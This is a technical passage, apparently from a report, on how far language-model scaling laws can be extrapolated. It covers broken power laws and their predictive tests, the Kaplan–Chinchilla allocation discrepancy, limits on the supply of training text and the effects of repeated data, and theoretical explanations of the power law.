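The long forecasts so far have assumed that the reducible loss keeps the same slope on logarithmic axes. But some measured curves have changed slope, and a few have risen for a while before falling again. Researchers call a change of slope a break, whether it is sharp or gradual.

### Where curves have bent

| Departure | Where researchers measured it | In language-model pretraining loss? |
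|---|---|---|
| Flat start before learning sets in | very small datasets; logic puzzles | yes, at the smallest scales |
| Lump at about 10^15 FLOP | change from one-layer to two-layer models | yes |
| Slope that is too steep at first | runs that share one batch size | yes |
| Abrupt slowdown during training | after 3,700 to 6,000 training steps | yes, within single runs |
| Double descent | translation models, as size or data grows | not in Kaplan and colleagues' runs |
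| Delayed sharp drop | four-digit addition | no, only on the narrow task |
| Levelling off | growth in one resource while another stays fixed | yes, but not yet at the entropy of text |

A flat start can occur within a single training run as well as on very small datasets. In one puzzle, a small network is given 40 bits and has to learn to tell whether four particular bits contain an even or odd number of ones. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* notes that the loss does not visibly fall for the first few hundred steps. The flat stretch in language modelling is probably much shorter, because learning which words are common lowers the loss.

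Besides the lump, Kaplan and colleagues found a gentler bend. They trained with a fixed batch of about half a million tokens per step, which wastes compute while the loss is high. By their formula, a run that ends at a loss of 4 nats has used 2.9 times the compute it would have needed with very small batches, but a run that ends at 2.5 nats has used only 1.2 times. Because the waste shrinks as runs get larger, the raw curve has an exponent of 0.057 instead of the corrected 0.050. This extra slope disappears once the waste is nearly gone. Someone who extended the raw curve would expect to halve the loss with 190,000 times the compute, but under the corrected curve it would take about a million times.

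*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) distinguishes the bias that comes from keeping a setting fixed across the ladder from real changes in slope. Mixed training data can cause a real change. A model soon learns most of what it can from the easy kinds of text, and the hard kinds then determine how fast the average loss falls.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, found a sharper break within single training runs. In models from 14 million to 7 billion parameters, the loss abruptly switches to a shallower line after a few thousand steps. The smallest model slowed down at a loss of 4.05 nats, with an exponent of only 0.013 afterwards, and the largest at 2.64 nats, with an exponent of 0.053.

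The proposed explanation is that improving the predictions for some tokens starts to make others worse. The change in average loss equals the average size of the changes on single tokens times 1 − D, where D is the share that cancels out. During the slowdown, D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself makes the average loss fall ten times more slowly. The changes on single tokens also shrank, but only by a third. Most scaling laws use the loss at the end of training, so this break affects them only if the smallest runs stop after a few thousand steps. But it shows that pretraining loss can bend sharply with no change in the architecture or the data.

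In double descent, the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the model or dataset grows. The rise usually comes near the size at which a model can only just fit all its training examples. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) studied examples from Nakkiran and colleagues, who had trained transformers to translate. Kaplan and colleagues saw no double descent in their language models. They noted that it may require training for far longer than usual, past the point where the test loss stops improving.

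Caballero and colleagues produced the delayed sharp drop themselves by training a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers. They used datasets of 144 to 1,008 examples, and the curve turned steeply downwards at about 415 examples. This model was trained only on addition. Sums make up very little of ordinary text, so a similar drop inside a general language model would barely change its average loss, even if it caused a jump in a benchmark score.

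The most familiar departure from a scaling law is levelling off, and so far this has always had a removable cause, such as a dataset that stayed fixed while the model grew.

### A power law with breaks

Caballero and colleagues proposed one formula for all these shapes. They borrowed it from astrophysics, where it describes a variety of physical phenomena. With n breaks, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ),

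where the product runs over the breaks, i = 1 to n. Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, and x is whatever grows, such as compute, data or parameters. With n = 0, the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor. Each break adds three constants.

With compute split optimally, the Chinchilla refit gives a curve close to 1.82 + 0.73·x^(−0.178), where x is compute in units of 10^20 FLOP. A hypothetical curve with one break could follow this one up to 10^24 FLOP, where the exponent halves.

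| Constant | Role | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| a | floor | 1.82 nats |
| b | height of the first segment | 0.73 nats at 10^20 FLOP |
| c₀ | exponent before the break | 0.178 |
| c₁ | change in the exponent at the break | −0.089 |
| d₁ | position of the break | 10^4, which is 10^24 FLOP |
| f₁ | width of the break | 0.2 |

Far below the break, x/d₁ is tiny and the square bracket is almost exactly 1, so the curve is the original power law. At 10^22 FLOP it gives a loss of 2.14 nats. Far above the break, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible and the whole factor becomes (x/d₁)^(−c₁), so the exponent is c₀ + c₁, or 0.089. At 10^31 FLOP the reducible loss is 0.034 nats, compared with 0.008 without the break.

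The constant f₁ sets how suddenly the change happens. The term (x/d₁)^(1/f₁) grows from 0.1 to 10 as x increases by 2f₁ orders of magnitude, which is roughly the width of the transition. The transition spans about 0.4 orders of magnitude when f₁ = 0.2 and about four when f₁ = 2.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* points out that adding two power laws also produces a broken law, though a restricted one. The slope can only become shallower, and the width depends on the difference between the two exponents, with f equal to 1 divided by that difference. For exponents of 0.178 and 0.089, f is about 11, so the transition spans about 22 orders of magnitude. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fitted a floor plus two power laws to models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. A sum like this can describe slow curvature but not a sharp drop.

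### How often the broken law predicted better

Caballero and colleagues tested the broken law on a public benchmark of 72 image-classification curves and 20 language curves. They fitted it and four simpler formulas to the smaller training runs on each curve, then predicted the larger ones. The broken law predicted best on 50 of the image curves and 15 of the language curves. The next-best formula came first on 10 image curves, and no simpler formula came first on more than two language curves. They suggest holding out the largest few of the points available for fitting and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts them.

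Counting wins doesn't show how large they were. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 and added other sets of curves. The table gives the typical error in the log of the predicted value, so 0.04 means about 4%. The "S-shaped curve" is a formula from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that starts flat and levels off at a floor.

| Curves | Power law with floor | S-shaped curve | Broken law |
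|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| Language tasks and small language models | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| Language-model loss alone | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 |
| Published language models | 0.055 (some fits failed) | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Double descent | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 |

The broken law clearly did best on double descent, which the other two formulas cannot describe because their curves never rise. It beat the S-shaped curve only slightly on the image and language averages. On the published language models, it did worst of all five formulas compared, probably because its extra constants were fitted to noise.

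The row for language-model loss matters most for long forecasts. Caballero and colleagues reported an average error on these five curves of about 0.07% for the broken law and 0.10% for the power law with a floor. In the repeat, the power law with a floor had the smaller error. All of these errors are so small that a break hardly seems necessary to describe pretraining loss over the measured range.

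Caballero and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code from runs with less than a hundred-thousandth of its compute. That is an impressively long extrapolation, but it covers only one curve with one held-out run. For GPT-3 models, they fitted the curve to results from seven model sizes and predicted the eighth. A one-break law has six constants, so seven points barely constrain it. They warned that on many other tasks the runs were too noisy for seven points to be enough.

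Some forecasts failed badly, mostly on one image dataset and on certain tasks from the BIG-Bench language benchmark. Caballero and colleagues judged by eye that in these cases the largest run used in the fit lay near or before a break.

### Breaks in several dimensions

A broken law has only one input, so it cannot describe how a break in model size depends on the amount of data. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, which Caballero and three co-authors published in May 2026, extends the broken law to several inputs at once, including parameters, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. With two inputs, a break is a line across a surface instead of a point on a curve.

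The new formula adds a penalty for each resource in short supply, as the Chinchilla law does. It handles an upper limit, such as the loss of random guessing, by adding reciprocals: 1/y = 1/limit + 1/y₀, where y₀ is the value without the limit. Separate terms allow the loss to rise because of overfitting or badly chosen settings.

In tests on held-out runs, the new formula had the lowest error on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. Neither the Chinchilla law nor its extension to repeated data had the lowest error on any task. On the Chinchilla runs, the new formula's typical error was 0.38%, compared with 1.72% for the standard law. For transformers trained at a constant learning rate, the errors were 0.8% and 7.2%, respectively.

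These results add to the evidence from other rival formulas that the standard law has the wrong shape, but they are less useful for choosing a replacement. A simpler version without the terms for overfitting and upper limits had an error of 0.44% on the Chinchilla runs, compared with 0.38% for the full version, and that difference is about the size of the stated margin of error. The Chinchilla runs also span only about three orders of magnitude, so the held-out runs can't be very far from the rest.

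### Seeing a break before it comes

Caballero and colleagues used the addition task to test how early they could predict a break, which occurred at a dataset size of about 415 examples. With real training runs, averaged over more than a thousand random seeds at each dataset size, they could extrapolate the curve only if the fit included datasets of at least 720 examples. Even with noise-free points generated from the fitted curve, to simulate unlimited training runs, they needed points up to 415, almost exactly at the break.

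In the formula, the curve before a sharp break is almost identical to a curve with no break, so extra runs before the break can't reveal it. A gradual break bends the earlier part of the curve, so enough runs with little noise can reveal it.

The Chinchilla example shows how much this depends on the width. The table gives the number of runs needed at each scale for the bend to differ from a straight line by two standard errors. The figures are for seven scales spaced half an order of magnitude apart, with 2% noise in the reducible loss and a floor that is known exactly.

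| Break that halves the exponent | Distance past the largest run | Runs needed at each scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual (f = 2) | 1 order | about 6 |
| Gradual (f = 2) | 3 orders | about 400 |
| Sharp (f = 0.2) | 1 order | about 90 billion |

A team could afford the six runs, except at the largest scales. Almost no one could afford four hundred, so in practice the sharp break goes undetected.

An unknown floor makes bends even harder to detect, because a bending curve looks much like one approaching its floor. Zhao and Ren warn that fitting several power laws to a narrow range turns small amounts of noise into large forecast errors. To get a stable starting point for a fit, they subtract the losses of neighbouring runs, which cancels the floor. If the runs are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis and follow one power law, each difference is a fixed fraction of the one before, so a changing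 fraction suggests a bend. But the differences are small. Near 10^22 FLOP, two runs half an order of magnitude apart in compute differ by about 0.06 nats, and seed noise of 0.008 nats in each would give that difference an error of about a fifth.

Lee and colleagues point out that a flat stretch may mean either that a curve has reached its floor or that it is about to drop. If the last fitted points are rising, the broken law predicts that the loss will rise forever, but real curves usually turn down again eventually.

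Data from before a sharp break often lose their value too, and Caballero and colleagues suggest leaving them out, much as Kaplan and colleagues left out their one-layer models. But in one of Caballero and colleagues' examples, only one fitted point lay beyond the last break, so the forecast had to rely on the earlier points.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* finds the same limit in several dimensions, again using noise-free simulated data, this time for the 40-bit puzzle. The formula can predict the curve beyond each break only if the fitted runs come close to that break. A ladder of runs can therefore cover a wide range of compute and still miss a break, such as one that appears only when large models train on very little data.

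### Whether enough breaks can fit anything

Statisticians object that, with enough breaks, the formula can match any smooth curve, so a good fit is no evidence that it is right. Caballero and colleagues concede that the formula is this flexible, but argue that it should be judged by its predictions for runs not used in the fit, and that a small number of breaks is usually enough.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* strengthens this reply by comparing the full formula with three stripped-down versions that can approximate the same set of curves, given enough breaks. The full formula predicted better than they did on 22 of the 32 tasks, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come from flexibility alone. On the Chinchilla runs, its error was 0.38%, compared with 0.99% for the version that has breaks but no separate penalties.

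This is a good answer to the charge of overfitting, but only over the distances tested. Beyond its last break, a broken law is a power law with a floor. The extra constants describe earlier bends. They improve the forecast mainly by making the final slope more accurate, and they don't help predict a later bend.

### Crossing ten unmeasured orders

A forecast across ten unmeasured orders of magnitude has to assume something about new breaks, and nearly all published forecasts assume there are none. The measured record is too short to support this. For illustration, if breaks occurred at random, on average once every six orders of magnitude, the chance of seeing none in six orders would be 37%, so the clean six-order fit of Kaplan and colleagues would be unsurprising. But the chance of at least one break in the next ten orders would be 81%.

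One break can cause a larger error than anything else in the forecast. In the Chinchilla example, the unbroken curve reaches a reducible loss of 0.008 nats at 10^31 FLOP. Reaching the same loss takes about 10^38 FLOP if the exponent halves at 10^24 FLOP, or 10^27.5 if it doubles there. By comparison, the 95% interval calculated earlier for a forecast spanning ten orders of magnitude, with a known floor and no breaks, extended only a factor of 4.6 in compute in either direction.

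It is reasonable to expect fewer surprises than this, because the known breaks in pretraining loss occur in very small models, early in training, or when someone keeps a setting fixed that should have changed with scale. Developers can avoid most of these by choosing better runs and retuning as they scale up. This is a good reason to trust a forecast one or two orders of magnitude beyond a well-run scaling ladder. It is a much weaker reason to trust a forecast ten orders beyond, because developers find such problems by training at the scale where they appear, and nobody has trained at that scale yet.

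## Fitted laws that contradict each other, and the supply of data

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one line to loss against compute and another to loss against data. When they extended both lines past their largest runs, the lines crossed, and the two laws contradict each other beyond that point.

### The crossing point

The compute line falls as C^(−0.050). The data line comes from large models trained on limited datasets and stopped before overfitting set in:

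L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095.

This is roughly the lowest loss that D tokens allow, however large the model is.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model. In their fits, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, so the data grew only as about C^0.26. At that rate, the loss on the data line falls roughly as C^(−0.03). The compute line falls nearly twice as fast, so it must eventually drop below the data line. At a million petaflop-days (8.6 × 10^25 FLOP), for example, the compute line gives a loss of 1.33 nats, but the data line gives a minimum of 1.49 for the tokens in such a run.

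"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that its law for loss against compute crosses its law for loss against data at about 10^4 petaflop-days (9 × 10^23 FLOP), with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. It cautions that these numbers could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. The paper's own constants produce a spread that large. It gives two formulas for the number of tokens in a compute-efficient run, 2 × 10^10·C^0.27 and 4 × 10^10·C^0.26, with C in petaflop-days. The first puts the crossing at 1.1 × 10^4 petaflop-days and the second at 1.1 × 10^5, even though their token counts differ by less than a factor of two at the first crossing.

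A related conflict concerned overfitting. To keep it under control, the dataset had to grow as C^0.54, but under compute-efficient training the data grew with an exponent only about half as large. A model trained this way would therefore start to overfit even if it never saw the same text twice.

Kaplan and colleagues interpreted the crossing as a sign that their laws break down there or earlier. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

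### What happened next

The fitted laws for compute and data contradict each other beyond the point where their predicted loss lines cross. If data grows with compute C as about C^0.5, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the data line falls as C^(−0.048), almost parallel to the compute line, and the crossing moves beyond 10^50 FLOP. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted cannot produce such a contradiction, because one equation gives the loss for every combination of parameters and data.

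The largest runs of late 2026 use about a thousand times the compute at the original crossing. The interpretation of 1.7 nats per token as the entropy of text, the lowest achievable loss, is probably wrong too. The text in the 2020 study averaged 4.3 characters per token, so 1.7 nats per token is 0.57 bits per character. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has since reached 0.48 bits per character on recent web text, though the texts and context lengths differ.

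In the meantime, developers had followed the older advice. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, was trained on 270 billion tokens. That took 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the compute at the crossing. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens, but Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of that size should be trained on about 3.7 trillion.

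The two rules can be compared at any budget. The last column uses the refitted Chinchilla constants to estimate how much of the compute the older rule wastes.

| Training compute | Best model size, Kaplan and colleagues | Best model size, Hoffmann and colleagues or 20 tokens per parameter | Extra compute the older rule needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 4.7 billion | 2.9 billion | small |
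| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP (Chinchilla) | 485 billion | 67 billion | about 3.5 times |
| 10^27 FLOP | 112 trillion | 2.9 trillion | about 40 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the first row by training a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one had the lower loss. The allocation rule was therefore off by a factor of 1.6 in model size at the top of the range it was fitted to, and by a factor of seven less than three orders of magnitude above that. Fitting over six or seven orders of magnitude did not prevent this, because the error was in the exponent, and training a small model at slightly the wrong size barely raises its loss.

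### Why the small models misled

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. The earlier study had used one long schedule for every run, instead of lowering the rate to match each run's length. In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this along with other candidates. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, started from a close copy of the 2020 set-up, and corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on a large web dataset:

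| Set-up | Exponent for best model size | Predicted best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
| Count the model's last layer | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 77 billion |

The copy starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88 and then corrected for their oversized batches.

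The last layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the parameter count understates the size of the larger models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%, which changes the slope of the fitted line. Warmup, the first part of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens in every run. Some small models should have trained on fewer tokens than that in total. They needed extra data to get past warmup, so as compute increased, the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly and the best model size seemed to grow fast.

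Learning-rate decay, originally suspected of causing the discrepancy, changed the exponent by only 0.03. But it lowered the loss substantially, so a training choice can greatly affect loss predictions while barely changing how to divide up compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by algebra. The embedding tables grow in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width. If N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, the total is

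N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3),

with ω about 47,500 for the Chinchilla models. Embeddings make up half the total when N is about 10 million, but less than 5% when N is a billion. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla law as true, generated artificial training curves for models of 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, and counted parameters as the 2020 study had. The fitted exponent came out at 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refit. The true relation was a curve, but over that range a straight line with nearly the published slope fitted it well.

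Their method also largely explains the gap between the two studies' exponents for loss. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.057 before correcting for batch size, while the Chinchilla refit gives 0.178 for the reducible loss. Fitting a line with no loss floor to the artificial curves gave 0.069, close to Kaplan's figure, so the two published exponents can describe much the same models.

More recent work disputes how much it matters how parameters are counted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and found that six ways of counting all gave reasonable results, while tuning mattered far more. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each scale, they saw no scaling law. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256. In models of 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the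 combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

This conflicts less with the earlier explanations than it seems to. A law can predict loss tolerably over a short range even if its allocation exponent is wrong, and the 2020 study included models thousands of times smaller than these. All three papers attribute the error to practices that distort results only a little in large models but a lot in small ones. Kaplan and colleagues got cleaner trends by excluding the embeddings, so their line was straight partly because of the same choice that biased the exponent.

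When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their own results separately, the fits gave different optimal model sizes. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large budgets.

### How much text a long extrapolation needs

Correcting the exponent removed the contradiction but greatly increased the amount of training text needed. The table gives the recommended number of training tokens, in trillions, under each rule.

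| Rule | 10^27 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP | 10^35 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 1.5 | 10 | 210 |
| Chinchilla refit | 50 | 1,500 | 400,000 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 58 | 1,800 | 580,000 |
| Original Chinchilla constants | 140 | 5,900 | 3,100,000 |

The web could supply enough data for a run of 10^35 FLOP under the 2020 rule, but it falls short by a factor of hundreds or more under any of the later rules.

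The usual estimates of supply come from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), who have since updated the paper. They multiplied the estimated number of pages in Google's index, 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page and got 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For the whole web, including pages that search engines do not index, they estimated 3,100 trillion tokens from the number of internet users.

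Most of that text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from filtering experiments that a developer could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without harming the model much. They then multiplied this usable portion by three to five, because training a model on the same text more than once can still improve it. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the updated work, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

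At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and the ends of the interval correspond to 3 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The central figure is about 27 times the compute of a 10^27 FLOP frontier run. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, frontier runs will reach that limit in roughly two years. Developers who use more than 20 tokens per parameter will reach the data limit sooner.

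A run of 10^30 FLOP needs six times the effective stock, and one of 10^35 needs about 1,900 times. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. Even at the higher rate, and with no filtering, accumulating enough new text for the 10^35 run would take more than a thousand years.

### What repetition does to the curve

When text runs short, a developer can train on it again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, found that this helps, with diminishing returns. Its law keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces D with an effective amount of data. For U unique tokens and R extra passes, or epochs, this is

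D_eff = U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))].

R* is a fitted constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value. If it were 15, four passes over a text would count as 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes as 10.5 times as much. No number of passes could count as more than 16 times as much.

In this formula an extra pass never hurts. Real models overfit, however. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 16 passes. They count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty, which in its simplest form is

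P·R·N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. Two of their test runs show the damage clearly. A model with 700 million parameters trained for five passes over 500 million tokens had a loss of 2.92 nats. The same model after ten passes, with twice the compute, had a loss of 3.02.

For the larger of those two budgets, Lovelace and colleagues' law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached 2.88 nats. The 2023 law recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, and that model reached 2.96 nats.

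Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with runs on fresh text. A token seen a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

2.7·(D/N)^0.24

passes, or between five and six at 20 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a suitable comparison, the final loss was higher than after a single pass over the same text.

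With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law reaches its lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, or 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Repetition therefore raises the optimal compute to roughly 40 times that of a single pass, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Within the range they tested, any further compute raises the loss, whether it goes to a larger model or to more passes. The order of repetition also matters. Replaying each chunk of data several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole set, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte at identical counts of parameters, tokens and passes, a difference that a formula in N and D alone cannot account for.

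Whether loss must eventually rise as models grow on fixed data depends on the training recipe. Bryant and Liu's law predicts that, for any fixed amount of unique data, loss rises once the model passes a certain size, even with unlimited compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found the same with standard settings on 200 million tokens, where a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The rise disappeared when the team tuned weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, to as much as 30 times the usual amount. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

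With tuning, the loss in *Pre-training under infinite compute* fell smoothly as model size grew, but towards an estimated floor of 3.43 nats set by the 200 million training tokens. The best standard model had reached 3.75. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated floor to 3.17. Both floors are extrapolated from only four model sizes. The paper estimates that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17.

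*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) addresses a different problem from Chinchilla. It looks for the lowest loss that any choice of training settings can reach when the amount of unique text is fixed and compute is unlimited. Forecasts based on compute alone leave this problem out because they assume that the supply of new text keeps pace with compute.

The refitted Chinchilla constants give an estimate of how much that assumption matters. If text stops at 300 trillion effective tokens, the data penalty never falls below 0.011 nats. With unlimited text, a run of about 2 × 10^30 FLOP would already have a reducible loss that low, so no run with the limited supply could beat it, even with 10^35 or 10^40 FLOP. At 10^35 FLOP, the limited supply raises the loss by only 0.009 nats, about the noise between random seeds. But it also makes a target loss slightly below the new minimum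 impossible to reach, while with unlimited text that target would be reachable with a lot of compute.

If the gain of 5.17 times held at this scale, the largest compute-optimal run could use about 27 times (5.17²) as much compute. But the largest dataset used to estimate the gain had 1.6 billion tokens, more than five orders of magnitude below the effective stock, and the gain assumes far more compute per token than a compute-optimal run would use.

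Developers can also look beyond public text. Villalobos and colleagues suggest synthetic data, private data and transfer from other kinds of data. They estimate that the web's images and video are equivalent to 1,650 trillion tokens. Adding the images and video, unfiltered, to the effective stock of text would provide just enough data for a run of 10^30 FLOP. But the model would then be learning to predict images and video as well as text, so the constants fitted to text would no longer apply.

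## Theories that explain the power law, and where they say it ends

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws without a theory of why the loss should follow a power law, but researchers have since proposed several. Each theory derives the law from an assumption about the data or learning. The same assumption usually implies a point at which the law stops, and that point matters as much as the exponent for a long extrapolation.

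### Dividing a smooth space into smaller regions

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assumed that a trained network maps its inputs onto a data manifold. This is a space with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, on which the right prediction varies smoothly. A model with N parameters can divide a d-dimensional manifold into about N regions and fit a straight-line approximation in each. The exponent then follows in three steps:

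1. N regions of width s fill the space when N = s^(−d), so the width is N^(−1/d).
2. A straight line misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to s².
3. Near the best possible prediction, the loss grows as the square of the error. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with a known number of inputs, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was poor for language models. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90, which implies an exponent of 0.044 or less. They treat 4/d as a minimum for the exponent, because a function with a simple structure is easier to learn. The language result is therefore compatible with the theory but gives it little support. The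 Chinchilla refit, which subtracts a floor, has an exponent of 0.348, which implies only 11.5 dimensions.

The theory does offer a reason for the power law to hold over a wide range of model sizes. In d dimensions, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, or 9 × 10^15 times as many if d is 53. Kaplan and colleagues' models spanned 6.3 orders of magnitude in size, but by this calculation the width of their regions varied by a factor of only 1.3. Ten more orders of magnitude of compute would allow about five more of parameters, which would shrink the regions by another factor of 1.2. A curve that was smooth over a 1.3-fold change in width could well stay smooth over another change of about that size. If d is 11.5, the factors are 3.5 and 2.7, and the argument is weaker.

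Sharma and Kaplan expect the power law to end when the model overfits a limited dataset or when the loss reaches the entropy of the data. They also suggest that the data manifold might be shaped like a pancake, with extra dimensions so thin that only a very large model can resolve them. Beyond that size, the manifold's effective dimension d would rise and the exponent would fall.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data, since with D training examples on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a test point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). The paper also derived the power law from kernels. A very wide network can behave like a linear model with a fixed set of features, and its kernel determines how strongly the data vary along each one. If the strength of the i-th feature falls as i^(−(1+a)) and D examples are enough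 to learn roughly D features, the strengths of the remaining features have a sum proportional to D^(−a). On a smooth manifold, a is proportional to 1/d, so the kernel and manifold accounts agree.

In the kernel account, the law stops when the features run out or another resource becomes the bottleneck. As a small model gets more data, its loss approaches a limit set by its size, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the amount of data. Bahri and colleagues found this exponent of 1 across a variety of networks and datasets. The link between the law's exponent and the dimension was less clear on standard image datasets.

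### Rare skills and rare words

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that models learn discrete skills and facts, each of which a model either has or lacks. If the k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a model with only the n most common skills still does badly on predictions that need the others, and these make up a share proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If every skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn, D tokens are enough for about D^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

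The theory worked on an artificial dataset of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but the average loss fell as a smooth power law. The evidence from language is much thinner. Loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083 across six of the Pythia models (a seventh, larger model did not fit the trend), so the frequency of the kth most common skill should fall as k^(−1.083). Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by how each would change the smallest model's parameters in training, and treated each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with an exponent of 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Subtracting 1 gives a scaling exponent of 0.24 with the same uncertainty, which is too imprecise to confirm much about a predicted value of 0.083.

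The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite, with 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. The original Chinchilla constants had the predicted order, with 0.285 for data and 0.339 for parameters, but the refit reversed it, with 0.366 for data and 0.348 for parameters. Given the refit's parameter exponent of 0.348, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.258, about five standard errors below the refit's 0.366.

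The exponent depends on how learning proceeds as well as on the skill frequencies. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the loss falls with training steps as a power law with exponent α/(α+1) if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, and with exponent α if the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Zhao and Ren worked out what happens if the number of features is finite. In the simplest version of their model, the reducible loss is proportional to n^(−α) − K^(−α), where n is the number of learned features and K is the total. Since K^(−α) is constant, the loss follows an exact power law towards a floor below the true one, until the last feature is learned and the loss stops falling. As with a sharp break, no scaling ladder could reveal this end in advance. If features appear in the data at random, the end is more gradual,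 and the remaining loss decays exponentially once nearly all of them have appeared.

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, makes a related argument about words. It links four laws through one number, v, between 0 and 1:

- **Zipf's law.** The frequency of the k-th most common word falls as k^(−1/v).
- **Heaps' law.** A text of D words contains about D^v different words, so the share of words that are new falls as D^(−(1−v)).
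- **Hilberg's hypothesis**, in the version that allows a positive floor. If each new word brings some minimum of unpredictable information, the uncertainty above the entropy rate falls no faster than D^(−(1−v)).
- **Neural scaling.** A model can learn no more from D tokens than they contain, so its reducible loss falls no faster than that either.

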